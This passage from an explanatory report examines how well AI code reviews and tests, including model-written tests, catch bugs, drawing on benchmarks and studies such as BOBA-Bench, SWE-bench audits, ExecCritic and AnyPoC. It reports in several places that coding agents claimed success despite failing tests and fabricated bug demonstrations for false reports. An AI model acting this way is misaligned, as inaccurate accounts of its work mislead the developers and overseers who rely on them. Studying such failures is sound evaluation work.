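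*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that models mostly find the same bugs and that combining them makes results worse. Its own figures undermine this. It reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 alone found 29.3% of the bugs, but that Haiku's findings combined with another model's covered at most 22.6%. Keeping every finding from both models can't cover fewer bugs than keeping only Haiku's, so there must be an error in the calculation.

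A panel of reviewers that catches more bugs may also object to more correct code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured both. Dong used short Python functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5, of which 110 passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones and 150 passed both. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, reviewed each function eight times. Dong then added eight reviews by Haiku itself and four by GPT-6 Astra. A function counted as flagged if any review called for blocking it. The last column below assumes that 20% of changes are wrong before review.

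| Reviews | Wrong code flagged | Correct code flagged | J | Chance that unflagged code is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.7% | About 4.5% | 0.06 | About 19% |
| 8 by GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% | 0.14 | 17.2% |
| 20 by three models | 48.2% | 36.0% | 0.12 | 16.8% |

The panel's twenty reviews caught far more bugs than one model's eight, but they also flagged more than twice as much correct code. When the whole panel found no bugs, that was hardly better evidence that the code was correct than when one model found none in eight attempts. A panel is useful to a team that can investigate every finding, but it adds little for a team that wants to rely on approvals.

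The rule for counting objections can also make a reviewer look more or less independent than it is. Dong tried Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from the same company as the model that wrote the code. In eight reviews of each function, Sonnet called for blocking only 4 of the 110 wrong functions, while Terra did so for 33, which looks like leniency toward a model from the same company. But when Dong counted every objection, including minor ones, Sonnet objected to 59% of the wrong functions and Terra to 34.5%. Sonnet also objected to more of the correct functions, 34% against 19%. Much of the apparent leniency therefore came from how Sonnet rated the severity of its findings. Different settings also made Sonnet's repeated reviews nearly identical, so repeating them added little.

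All twenty reviews missed the same 57 of the wrong functions. Two models that rated these cases for Dong judged that 44 of the descriptions didn't settle which result the hidden tests expected. But some reviews did flag other functions with unclear descriptions.

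## What running tests establishes, and what it leaves open

To count the wrong functions that all twenty reviews missed, Dong needed the results of running the functions on hidden tests. Those results may have been wrong for some functions, because tests have error rates too, though their errors have different causes than a reviewer's.

### How much a run of passes shows

A reader works out what code would do, while a test runs the code and compares its output with an answer fixed in advance. A pass shows that the code gives the expected output for the one input tested. Many passes can also support a statistical upper limit on how often the program fails on other inputs.

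Let p be the share of inputs on which a program fails. A test on one randomly chosen input passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n passes, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step relies on ln(1 − p) being close to −p when p is small. So after n passes and no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This means that if the failure rate were any higher, n passes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The 95% isn't the probability that this particular program is good, which also depends on how good such programs usually are.

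Ron and colleagues had coding agents write missile-interceptor programs, each of which had to pass 200 random tests. Passing puts a bound of about 1.5% on a program's failure rate, and all 48 programs that passed stayed within it when later run on a million inputs. The worst failed on 10,469 of them, or 1.05%, and a program with that failure rate has about a 12% chance of passing the 200 tests. A program with a low failure rate can still have faults, and 21 of the 48 failed at least once in the million. The 200 tests had rejected only four programs for wrong answers. The other 17 rejected attempts either crashed at once or never produced the required program.

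| Share of inputs on which the program fails | Chance of passing 200 random tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.004% | 59 |
| 1.05% (the worst accepted program) | 12% | 285 |
| 0.042% (the circle error) | 92% | About 7,150 |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | About 300,000 |

The middle column is a false acceptance rate. For the circle error it is 92%, about as high as the lenient reviewers' rate in BOBA-Bench. However, random tests are likely to miss a fault only if it rarely causes a failure on inputs of that kind, whereas a reviewer can overlook a fault that affects one order in ten. Adding tests also keeps lowering the rate. Going from 200 tests to 7,150 cuts it from 92% to 5% for the circle error, while Dong's twenty reviews still left more than half of the wrong functions unflagged.

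A program can still fail after passing a very long run of tests. For the 27 programs that never failed in a million tests, the upper bound is three failures per million inputs. That is low enough for most purposes, but a system that handles ten million inputs a day could still fail on 30 of them.

### When the bound applies

The calculation assumes that testers draw inputs at random from those the program will receive in use, but Ron and colleagues drew theirs evenly from the whole range of possible inputs. Radar echoes from an object on a smooth path would tend to lie nearly in a line, which is when the circle error does the most damage. In real use, those programs might therefore have failed far more often than 0.042% of the time.

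In most test suites, people choose the inputs rather than drawing them at random. A thousand tests on orders of 50 would show no more about the discount than one does. But well-chosen inputs can find faults with far fewer tests than random ones. If one order in a thousand is for exactly 100, then 200 orders picked at random from the shop's records have an 82% chance of missing the fault, while a tester who deliberately tries 100 finds it immediately. Nobody can put a number like 3/n on the risk that remains after such tests, because that risk depends on how well the tester guessed where the faults would be.

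The expected answers also have to be right. In the agents' experiment, those answers came from a reference program in Python, which the researchers had checked with 82 tests of its own. The researchers counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output bits differed from the reference program's output. If the reference program and an agent's program shared a fault, their outputs would match and the test would pass.

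The passes also apply only to the version of the code that was tested. Rerunning the same tests after an edit is a good way to check whether the edit broke any of those cases. But if a programmer or an agent keeps editing until all 200 tests pass, the 200 inputs are no longer a random sample, because the code has been fitted to them. A valid bound would then require a new random sample of inputs.

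### Human readers against human testers

Experiments on people don't support the conclusion that reading code is a weaker check than running it. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985; journal version 1987), Basili and Selby had 32 professional programmers and 42 students look for faults in programs of 145 to 365 lines. The four programs contained 34 faults in total. One closely resembled the shop's mistake. A program that should have indexed only words of more than three letters also indexed words of exactly three.

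Each participant used three techniques, each on a different program. Readers had the specification and the source code but couldn't run anything. They worked out what each small piece of code did, combined the pieces into a description of the whole program, and compared it with the specification. Functional testers had the specification and could run the program, but couldn't see its source code. They chose inputs based on the specification, including boundary values. Structural testers chose inputs based on the source code, aiming to execute every statement, and saw the specification only when judging the outputs.

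| Technique (professionals only) | Faults found per program | Faults found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 5.09 | 3.33 |
| Functional testing | 4.47 | 1.84 |
| Structural testing | 3.25 | 1.82 |

The professionals' programs had about nine faults on average, so even the readers missed nearly half. In one of the two student groups, reading did about as well as functional testing, and both did better than structural testing. In the other group, the techniques didn't differ significantly.

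The testers' inputs exposed an average of 5.61 faults per program in the professional group, more than the 5.09 that readers reported. But the testers had to compare the outputs with the specification by eye, and they noticed only about 70% of the faults their inputs exposed. A modern automated test avoids this problem because somebody writes the expected output beforehand and software does the comparing. With that help, the testers might have matched the readers or beaten them.

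The experiment also casts doubt on coverage, a popular measure of how thorough tests are. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. The professionals' tests reached 97% on average, yet the testers found fewer than half of the faults, and those with higher coverage didn't find more. Almost all of them were near 100%, however, so there was little variation to analyze. Tests can execute every line and still miss a fault, as orders of 50 and 150 do with the shop's discount calculation. Coverage also can't measure code that a programmer forgot to write. When people used structural testing, 44% found none of the faults that consisted of something missing.

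Readers found more faults in how parts of a program relied on each other, while functional testers found more cases of the program taking the wrong path. Readers were also the best at estimating what share of the faults they had found. Their estimates followed the true share fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.79. Functional testers' estimates showed no relation to the true share, although the professionals preferred functional testing and believed it was the most effective.

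Later experiments produced conflicting rankings. Juristo, Vegas and colleagues' *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (2012) reports eight versions of a similar experiment with students, six of which included reading. The two testing techniques scored 78% and 79%, and reading scored 47%. But testers got credit for choosing an input that would expose a fault, even if they didn't notice the fault, while readers had to report it. If the students noticed 70% of what their tests exposed, as Basili and Selby's testers did, testing would have scored about 55%, much closer to reading. Roper, Wood and Miller's *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques* (1997), a study of 47 students, found the techniques about equally effective alone and much more effective in combination.

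So a person reading carefully can find about as many faults as a round of testing, at least in programs of a few hundred lines. This doesn't show that a model's approval is equally good. The readers in these experiments reconstructed the whole program's behaviour and checked it against a specification, which is far more work than skimming a pull request. BOBA-Bench's reviewers also had a specification and could run code, but most of them accepted most of the wrong changes.

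### A bug that passed reviews and tests

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that got past nearly every kind of check a software company uses. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning from earlier in a session so that the model can see why it made each edit. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic released a change intended to make it cheaper to resume a session after a break of more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, but it kept clearing reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, and users complained that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive.

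The change had passed several human and automated code reviews. It had also passed unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests (which check the whole product), and further automated verification. Anthropic's staff had been using the product themselves. The company still took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and it released a fix on April 10.

An ordinary test could have exposed the bug, but it would have had to simulate an hour's break, then send at least two messages and check that the software had kept the reasoning from the first. The correct and faulty versions both clear the old reasoning on the first turn after a break, so they differ only from the second turn on. Ten thousand passes on sessions without a break would not put an upper limit on the failure rate in sessions with one.

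Anthropic staff's own use of Claude Code was a weaker check than it seemed, because the version tested must be the version customers use. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), employees were running different versions from the public. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made the problem harder to reproduce, and a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the problem in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact version customers get.

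Once engineers knew the cause, they ran Anthropic's code reviewer on the faulty changes again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant repositories, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. A model's review can therefore catch a fault that a large set of tests has missed, which is a good reason to use both. Anthropic is giving its reviewer access to more repositories. But this was a single bug that engineers already knew about, so it is limited evidence of the reviewer's reliability. Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts it made or how many false alarms the reviewer raised on similar changes without a bug.

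Tests that were too narrow missed a second problem that month. Anthropic added an instruction telling the model to keep its answers short after several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When engineers later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop in performance, and they removed the instruction.

### Tests with the wrong answer

In the examples so far, the expected answers were correct, but they come from people or programs that can be mistaken. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from jansson, a library for handling data. According to its description, one function returns the number of elements in an object, or 0 if given anything else. The human programmer's version returned −1 in that second case, while the versions three models wrote from the description all returned 0. The models' code had other errors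 and wouldn't compile, but a tester who took the expected answers from the human version would also have marked the 0 as an error, even though it matched the description.

This also happens in tests that experts have checked. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding models, contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem description and the project's code, and its change has to pass hidden tests taken from the project. Three engineers had independently reviewed each task to remove unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The reviewers, at least six engineers per task, found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

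In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the solution that didn't matter. One set of tests used a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution without a function of that name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

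Flawed tests are more common among the tasks that models keep failing, so the 59.4% isn't typical of the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, and OpenAI didn't audit all 500. Even so, three careful readers had approved all 82.

Some models passed flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered a feature from a later version of the software, including the name the hidden tests required. Passing this way is better evidence of what the model had seen in training than of its ability to fix bugs.

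### Tests that let incomplete work through

Tests that reject correct code waste time, but tests that accept faulty code are the bigger problem for a team deciding whether to trust a pass. OpenAI found both kinds in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark it had recommended. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

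Some of the broken tasks had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. Engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. The figure was 4.1% in OpenAI's own process, in which AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. The gap shows how much judgement goes into deciding whether tests are thorough enough.

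Even the higher figure may be too low. OpenAI closely examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, and the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. Those records can include correct solutions that a test wrongly rejected, but not incorrect solutions that it wrongly accepted.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked for such cases in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, nearly all of which had passed the hidden tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers didn't know which changes came from models.

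The maintainers would have merged 68% of the human changes, even though their projects had accepted all of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the models' changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

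Only part of that difference is about correctness. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, though such changes can still do what their specifications require. They rejected others for not fixing the problem or for breaking something else. According to The Decoder, many of the rejections were for functional errors like these. If the maintainers were right, the hidden tests had passed code that didn't work.

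The maintainers probably weren't right every time. They couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks on these old versions of the code, so they based their objections mostly on reading it, and they also turned down about a third of the human-written changes. METR also showed them some changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid change. The tests did much better here than OpenAI's audit suggests, but the sample is small and OpenAI had deliberately looked where models failed most often.

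The share of passing changes that maintainers would reject is probably different today. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Each model had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas human contributors normally can. METR was lenient in one respect, telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests because nobody had asked the models to write any.

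## When a model writes the tests for its own code

The tests in SWE-bench came from a project's developers, who did not write the code being judged. Coding agents usually write their own tests too, so the same agent writes both the code and the expected answers.

### How one misreading gets into both

Suppose a library charges 2 coins for each day a book is late, except the first day. A book three days late should cost 4 coins. A model takes the rule to mean that books only one day late are free, and writes:

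```
def fine(days_late):
    if days_late <= 1:
        return 0
    return days_late * 2
```

This charges 6 coins for three days. If the same model then writes tests based on the same reading of the rule, they will check for fines of 0 coins after one day, 4 after two and 10 after five. All three tests will pass, although the correct fines for two and five days are 2 and 8. The passes show only that the code and the tests follow the same reading.

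Tests can miss a bug even when their expected answers are all correct, if the model overlooked the same case in both the code and the tests. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bug that appears only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case fixes the function for other lists, tests it only on those, and reports success. Asking it for more tests may not help, because it may overlook the empty list again.

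### What the test writer has read

A model can write tests after reading the code, or in a new session from the specification alone. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) compared the two in *On the risk of coding before testing*. Five models wrote ten solutions to each task in three public collections of Python problems. For each task, the researchers kept the faulty solution that failed the fewest reference tests, and then asked for a test suite.

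Test suites that a model wrote just after the faulty code, in the same conversation, caught 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for suites written from the task description alone. All five models did better without the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points. When a model could see the code, adding the description improved the result by only about 2 points. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to check its tests afterwards, didn't close the gap.

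The difference lies mainly in the expected outputs. Both kinds of suite ran at least 95% of the lines on average. Suites written from the description were often less likely to include an input on which the faulty and correct programs give different outputs. They caught more faults anyway, apparently because they more often expected the correct output. Even so, they missed three-quarters of the faults. The faults were deliberately hard, but a new session clearly doesn't remove everything the author and the tester have in common.

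Real bugs show a similar pattern. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) used 318 functions from open-source Java projects, each in a buggy and a repaired version. One function should return true if two pieces of text contain the same characters. The buggy version returned false when the program stored them as different types of object. A model that read this version wrote a test requiring the wrong answer.

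The table gives averages for eleven models, some tested in two modes. A test "requires the bug" if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the repaired one, and "catches the bug" if it fails on the buggy version and passes on the repaired one.

| What the model read | Tests that require the bug | Tests that catch the bug | Functions whose bug was caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.8% | 3.0% | 45 of 318 |
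| A description that a model inferred from the buggy code | 2.7% | 4.5% | 73 of 318 |
| Neither, only the surrounding code | 1.6% | 2.5% | 55 of 318 |
| Repaired code | 0.5% | 8.5% | Not reported |

Most tests neither catch the bug nor require it in order to pass, because buggy and repaired code behave alike on most inputs. But models that read the buggy code wrote more tests requiring the bug than tests catching it. They also caught bugs in fewer functions than when they couldn't see the function's code. Tests from models that reason before answering required the bug more often than tests from other models (4.6% against 2.9%), perhaps because the reasoning models are better at working out what the code does.

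The projects' developers introduced these bugs, not the models that wrote the tests. So having someone else write the tests isn't enough if that person or model takes the expected answers from the code. A second tester who reads only the library's rule is more likely to expect 4 coins for three days, unless the wording misleads that tester too.

### Suites written from the specification alone

Tests written without the code have a different weakness, as they often reject correct programs. In a side experiment to BOBA-Bench, Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from a specification, eight for one request in each project. They ran each suite on the developers' correct program and, where they had one, on a wrong program the same model had written for that request.

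| Model | Suites that passed the correct program | Suites that failed wrong programs | Projects behind the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |

The figures for wrong programs are very rough. Kimi K3's 68.5% comes from eight projects, and the margin of error gives a range of 43% to 93%. The figures for correct programs are more precise, with margins of about 8 points either way.

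A single bad test can make a suite fail a correct program. If a suite has 20 tests and each independently has a 97% chance of being right, all 20 are right only 54% of the time. So most of the tests in these suites may have been correct. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) also reports many tests that check for the wrong behaviour. When a test fails, an agent has to work out whether the fault is in the code or the test, and if it trusts a bad test, it will damage working code.

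This also helps explain why running code helped the reviewers in BOBA-Bench so little. Their own tests failed the wrong program and passed the correct one in only 2% to 13% of pairs, depending on the reviewer. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate.

### A passing run before submission

Cuadron and Gupta also examined what ten models did before submitting 55,487 finished requests. The models ran tests before 97% of submissions. Excluding failures carried over from earlier requests, 8.3% of submissions that followed a passing test run contained a new error, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. Of the submissions with new errors, 59% came after a passing run.

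These figures imply that about 61% of the correct submissions and 59% of the wrong ones followed a passing test run. By the earlier odds formula, learning that the agent's tests passed barely changes the odds that its work is correct.

The tests may still have helped the agent remove many errors before it submitted. The agents also didn't write all of these tests themselves. In a smaller sample from earlier runs of five models, Cuadron and Gupta looked at cases where an agent's last test run passed and it claimed success, but the code it submitted had an error. In half of those cases, the last run used the project's existing tests.

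Some agents also submitted work after seeing a relevant test fail. In at least 43 of 300 errors in that sample, a test that later failed in the hidden check had already appeared in the agent's own test output, and it was still failing the last time it appeared there.

### Tests that suit the model's own mistakes

Models may also choose test inputs that mainly catch the kinds of mistakes models make. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, collected 1,840 programming-contest problems and an average of 37 wrong solutions written by people for each problem. Three open models wrote 50 tests per problem, many of which were invalid when checked against a correct program. The test suites often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong solutions, and they caught all of them on fewer than one problem in ten.

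Ma and colleagues mapped the errors in programs and found that models' errors clustered tightly, while people's were widely scattered. Test suites built mainly from model-generated data missed many more human bugs than model bugs. They call this a "homogenization trap", in which tests concentrate on the kinds of failure that models produce.

The models' tests seem to miss bugs in the models' own code as well as in human code, which matters to a team whose code comes from a model. The models' solutions passed their own tests easily but did substantially worse on a contest site's official tests. A model's tests may overlook the same things as its code, or the tests may just have been too easy. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and the models are now old.

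Adding tests of the same kind has limited value. Ma and colleagues approximate the share of faulty programs that n tests catch as:

share caught ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r))

Here p is the average chance that one test exposes a fault, and r is the correlation between tests, which is high when they tend to catch the same faulty programs. If p is 10% and the tests are independent, 50 tests catch 99.5% of faulty programs. If r is 0.05, they catch about 78%, and adding more tests cannot raise that above 88%.

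The researchers observed this levelling off with random inputs, even though a correct program supplied the answers. On one contest site's problems, 100 such tests caught 83% of the wrong solutions. When a model first studied people's correct and failed solutions, 50 tests caught about 94%. The extra information came from outside the model, and a team building something new won't have past attempts to draw on.

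### Training a model to write better tests

By September 2026, Tao and colleagues had trained a model specifically to write tests. In their system, ExecCritic, one agent reads a bug report and the unrepaired code and writes a test. Software accepts the test only if it fails on the unrepaired code, since a test that already passes can't show that a repair worked. A second agent then repairs the code. It sees the test's output after each attempt and can revise its repair up to five times, but it cannot change the test.

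A test counted as valid if it failed on the unrepaired code and passed on the developers' repair. Before training, a small Qwen model wrote valid tests for 22% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Training it to imitate 5,000 transcripts of a stronger model raised the figure to 40%. Tao and colleagues then raised it to 62% with reinforcement learning, which rewarded valid tests and gave a larger reward to those that also distinguished correct from incorrect repairs among other attempts. GPT-5.6 reached 88% without this training.

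The quality of the tests decided whether they helped. With the same untrained repair agent throughout, the share of bugs it fixed was:

| Source of the test | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% |
| Same model, untrained | 57.3% |
| Same model, trained to write tests | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 65.3% |
| A developers' test from the benchmark's own grading suite | 69.4% |

So the untrained model's tests were worse than having no tests. The acceptance rule can't screen out tests with wrong expected answers, because they usually fail on the unrepaired code too. The repair agent then edits its code to satisfy a mistaken requirement. With both agents trained, the system fixed 72.6% of the bugs, though it used more computation than a single attempt.

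A model can benefit from its own tests when it writes them separately and well. GPT-5.6's score rose from 81.5% to 85.7% with tests from another GPT-5.6 agent. On SWE-Bench Pro, where fixes usually have to satisfy more tests, its score rose by only 0.7 points. Tao and colleagues warn that the two agents, despite working from separate contexts, "can still share a mistaken interpretation of the issue".

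GPT-5.6 looks much better here than in BOBA-Bench, where only 30% of its suites passed the correct program, but the tasks were different. In ExecCritic, the agent writes a focused test of one reported bug, can explore the existing code, and gets five tries to write a test that fails on that code. In BOBA-Bench, the model had to write a suite covering a whole request from the specification alone. SWE-bench Verified is also old enough that models may have memorized some of the answers.

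### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing lets a team measure how sensitive a test suite is to bugs without a collection of known bugs. A mutant is a copy of the program with one planted change, and the suite "kills" it if at least one test fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, excluding those that behave exactly like the original program.

Five mutants of the library's faulty code give these results:

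| Planted change | One day, expecting 0 | Two days, expecting 4 | Five days, expecting 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `<= 1` becomes `< 1` | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| `<= 1` becomes `<= 2` | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| `* 2` becomes `+ 2` | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| `* 2` becomes `* 3` | Pass | Fail | Fail |

With only the first two tests, the suite scores 80%. The surviving mutant adds 2 where the program should multiply by 2, and the two calculations give the same result only when the delay is two days. A programmer who looks at this mutant can see that the suite needs a test with a longer delay, and the test at five days raises the score to 100%. Line coverage wouldn't have revealed the gap, because the first two tests already run every line.

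The program is still wrong, however. Mutation testing treats the existing program as correct and measures whether the tests fail when it changes, so tests copied from faulty code can score very well. If somebody corrects the last line to `(days_late - 1) * 2`, the tests at two and five days fail, and mutation testing would count the correction as another planted fault that the tests caught.

A correct suite can even get a lower raw score than a wrong one. Suppose the team corrects the program and changes the expected answers to 0, 2 and 8. The tests now catch only four of the same five changes. The one they miss replaces `<= 1` with `< 1`, which has no effect because the last line also gives 0 for one day. No test can kill that mutant, so until somebody identifies and excludes it, the correct suite scores 80%, compared with 100% for the wrong one.

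Tao and colleagues' training method is close to mutation testing with realistic mutants, because it runs each test on several attempted repairs. Unlike mutation testing, it also requires the test to pass on the developers' repair. This checks the test's expected answer against an independently written program, which a team writing new code usually doesn't have.

### Crashes and later regressions

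Model-written tests are most dependable when the model doesn't have to work out the correct output from the specification. If a function crashes on an empty list, nearly any test that supplies an empty list will fail, whatever output it expects. Konstantinou and colleagues excluded solutions that crashed, so their 14% and 25% describe only programs that ran normally and gave a wrong result. Both figures would probably be higher with crashes included, but none of these studies measured by how much.

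The other strength is catching regressions, which are later changes that break working behaviour. According to Konstantinou and colleagues, most tools that generate tests aim at this, and so assume that the current code is right. The Java experiment shows how well this can work when that assumption holds. Running tests written from the repaired code on the buggy version simulates a later change that introduces the bug. One failing test is enough to reveal the bug, and Zhao and colleagues found that 8.5% of these tests caught it, nearly three times the share for tests written from buggy code.

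Tests can catch regressions only if they stay in the project. In one BOBA-Bench chain of requests, GPT-5.6 added three methods of defining a command, two of which also had to work alone. The next request, in a new session, required all three to work together. Because the code was new, the model concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve and redesigned it. All 41 tests for that part of the project passed, but the two methods that had to work alone no longer did. Hidden tests from the previous request exposed the failure, and the agent could have caught it if a copy of those tests had been visible in the project.

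In a related experiment, Cuadron and Gupta left the developers' tests for earlier requests in place. For the two models with clean data, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points. Part of the gain may have come from names and conventions that the tests revealed.

A failing regression test shows that behaviour has changed. A programmer has to check the specification to find out whether the change is a mistake.

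## Turning a reviewer's claim into checked evidence

When a model reports a bug, a team can ask for a test that fails because of that bug and have software run it. The model still has to identify the possible problem, but the team no longer relies on its opinion about whether the problem exists. Several other checks work similarly, and each still requires people to assume something.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What people still assume |
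|---|---|---|---|
| Failing test | The code and a suspected bug | A run that shows the bug, or nothing | The test expects the right answer |
| Outside verdict | Finished work | "Failed", or silence | Whoever gives the verdict is right |
| Comparison of programs | Several programs for one task, and many inputs | An input on which they disagree, or none | The task has one right answer, and the programs don't share a mistake |
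| Type checker or static analyser | The code | Warnings about certain kinds of error | The code has no errors of other kinds |
| Solver | The code and a requirement, both as formulas | An input that breaks the requirement, or proof that none exists | The formulas match the real program and the real requirement |
| Proof checker | A program, a specification and a proof | Acceptance or rejection of the proof | The specification is right |

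### From suspicion to repair

For the shop's discount, a reviewer that suspects `total > 100` is wrong could submit the test for a total of exactly 100, which fails on the proposed code. Someone checks the test's expected price against the shop's rule. The author then corrects the code, the test passes, and the team keeps it as a regression test.

The reviewer shouldn't be the only one to run the test, because agents asked to demonstrate a bug tend to claim success even when the bug doesn't exist. In *AnyPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex 192 bug reports, half of them false, about seven large systems, including Firefox and SQLite. For each report, the agents had to either write a test that demonstrated the bug or say they couldn't. Given a false report, Claude Code produced a supposed demonstration 96% of the time and Codex 85%. The researchers rejected tests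 for faults such as imitating the system instead of running it.

AnyPoC, the researchers' own system, divides the job among several agents. One checks the report's facts against the code and its documentation. A second writes a test, runs it and saves the output. A third, which can't see the second agent's reasoning, decides what output would prove the bug, reruns the test in a fresh workspace and looks for that output. It also rejects tests that depend on conditions no real user would create. AnyPoC turned down 85% of the false reports when it used Claude Code and 96% when it used Codex. Half of those reports were ones it had already rejected once, which inflates those rates, but it also turned down most of the 48 false reports that came from people, 40 with Claude Code and 47 with Codex.

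The researchers then used AnyPoC on about 2,700 reports from a simple bug-finding agent, most of them wrong or duplicates. Three people were enough to sort them, and they found 121 new bugs. Developers have confirmed 108 of these, fixed 92, and adopted 46 of the tests.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a similar experience. According to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, early attempts to have models read the code for security flaws raised too many false alarms to be practical. Mozilla now tells the model that a certain part of the code contains a bug and requires it to build a test case that triggers the bug. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 bugs that Claude Mythos Preview found this way. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* also says that small test cases let engineers quickly confirm an earlier set of reports. Anthropic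 had three researchers reproduce the first of those bugs before reporting it with a fix that Claude had proposed.

For many browser bugs, a tool called AddressSanitizer can serve as the test oracle. It reports when a program uses memory it shouldn't, so nobody has to work out the correct output. Business rules have no such tool. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated tests that pass on the existing code and fail on a proposed change. A failure proves that the change altered the code's behavior, but most changes are meant to do that. For example, introducing the shop's discount would break a test that expects an order of 150 to cost 150.

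So someone has to judge whether the new behaviour is intended. The team at Meta showed 41 such failures to engineers, who confirmed 8 as bugs, including 4 that would have caused serious failures in use. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm, so asking them was well worthwhile.

### When no test appears

A failing test can prove that a reviewer found a real bug, but the lack of one doesn't prove that the reviewer was right to approve the code. Zhao and colleagues assume that a valid test implies a valid report "but not vice versa", and they don't attempt to prove that code has no bugs. In their results, AnyPoC produced a valid test for only 24 of 48 real, human-reported bugs with Claude Code and 26 with Codex.

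Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this step separately in *WitnessGym*. They planted bugs in six Java projects and told agents what kind of bug to expect and where it was. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, wrote a working test in 68.9% of cases. For one kind of bug, its success rate fell from 80% to 52% as the number of functions involved grew. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer also has to find the bug first. If it finds half of all bugs and can demonstrate 69% of those, about 35% of all bugs will end up with a test.

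A team that discards every finding that lacks a test will have fewer false alarms but miss more bugs. It can catch some of those bugs by keeping these findings as questions for the code's author.

Agents miss even more bugs when they search a whole project. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 projects fixed over 18 months, then had agents search the code from before those fixes. The best run found 20.8% of those bugs, and the agents mostly found other ones. A panel of models, told to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input, confirmed about 85% of a sample of the agents' findings. Compared with the bugs maintainers fixed, these included more local slips, such as wrong comparisons, and fewer cases where the code failed to handle an input it should support.

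Agents built on different models also found similar kinds of bugs, so if one agent reports no bugs, a second agent reporting none may add little evidence that the code is correct. These percentages don't measure how often a review of one change misses bugs, because that is a much smaller search. About a tenth of the reference bugs may also be wrong.

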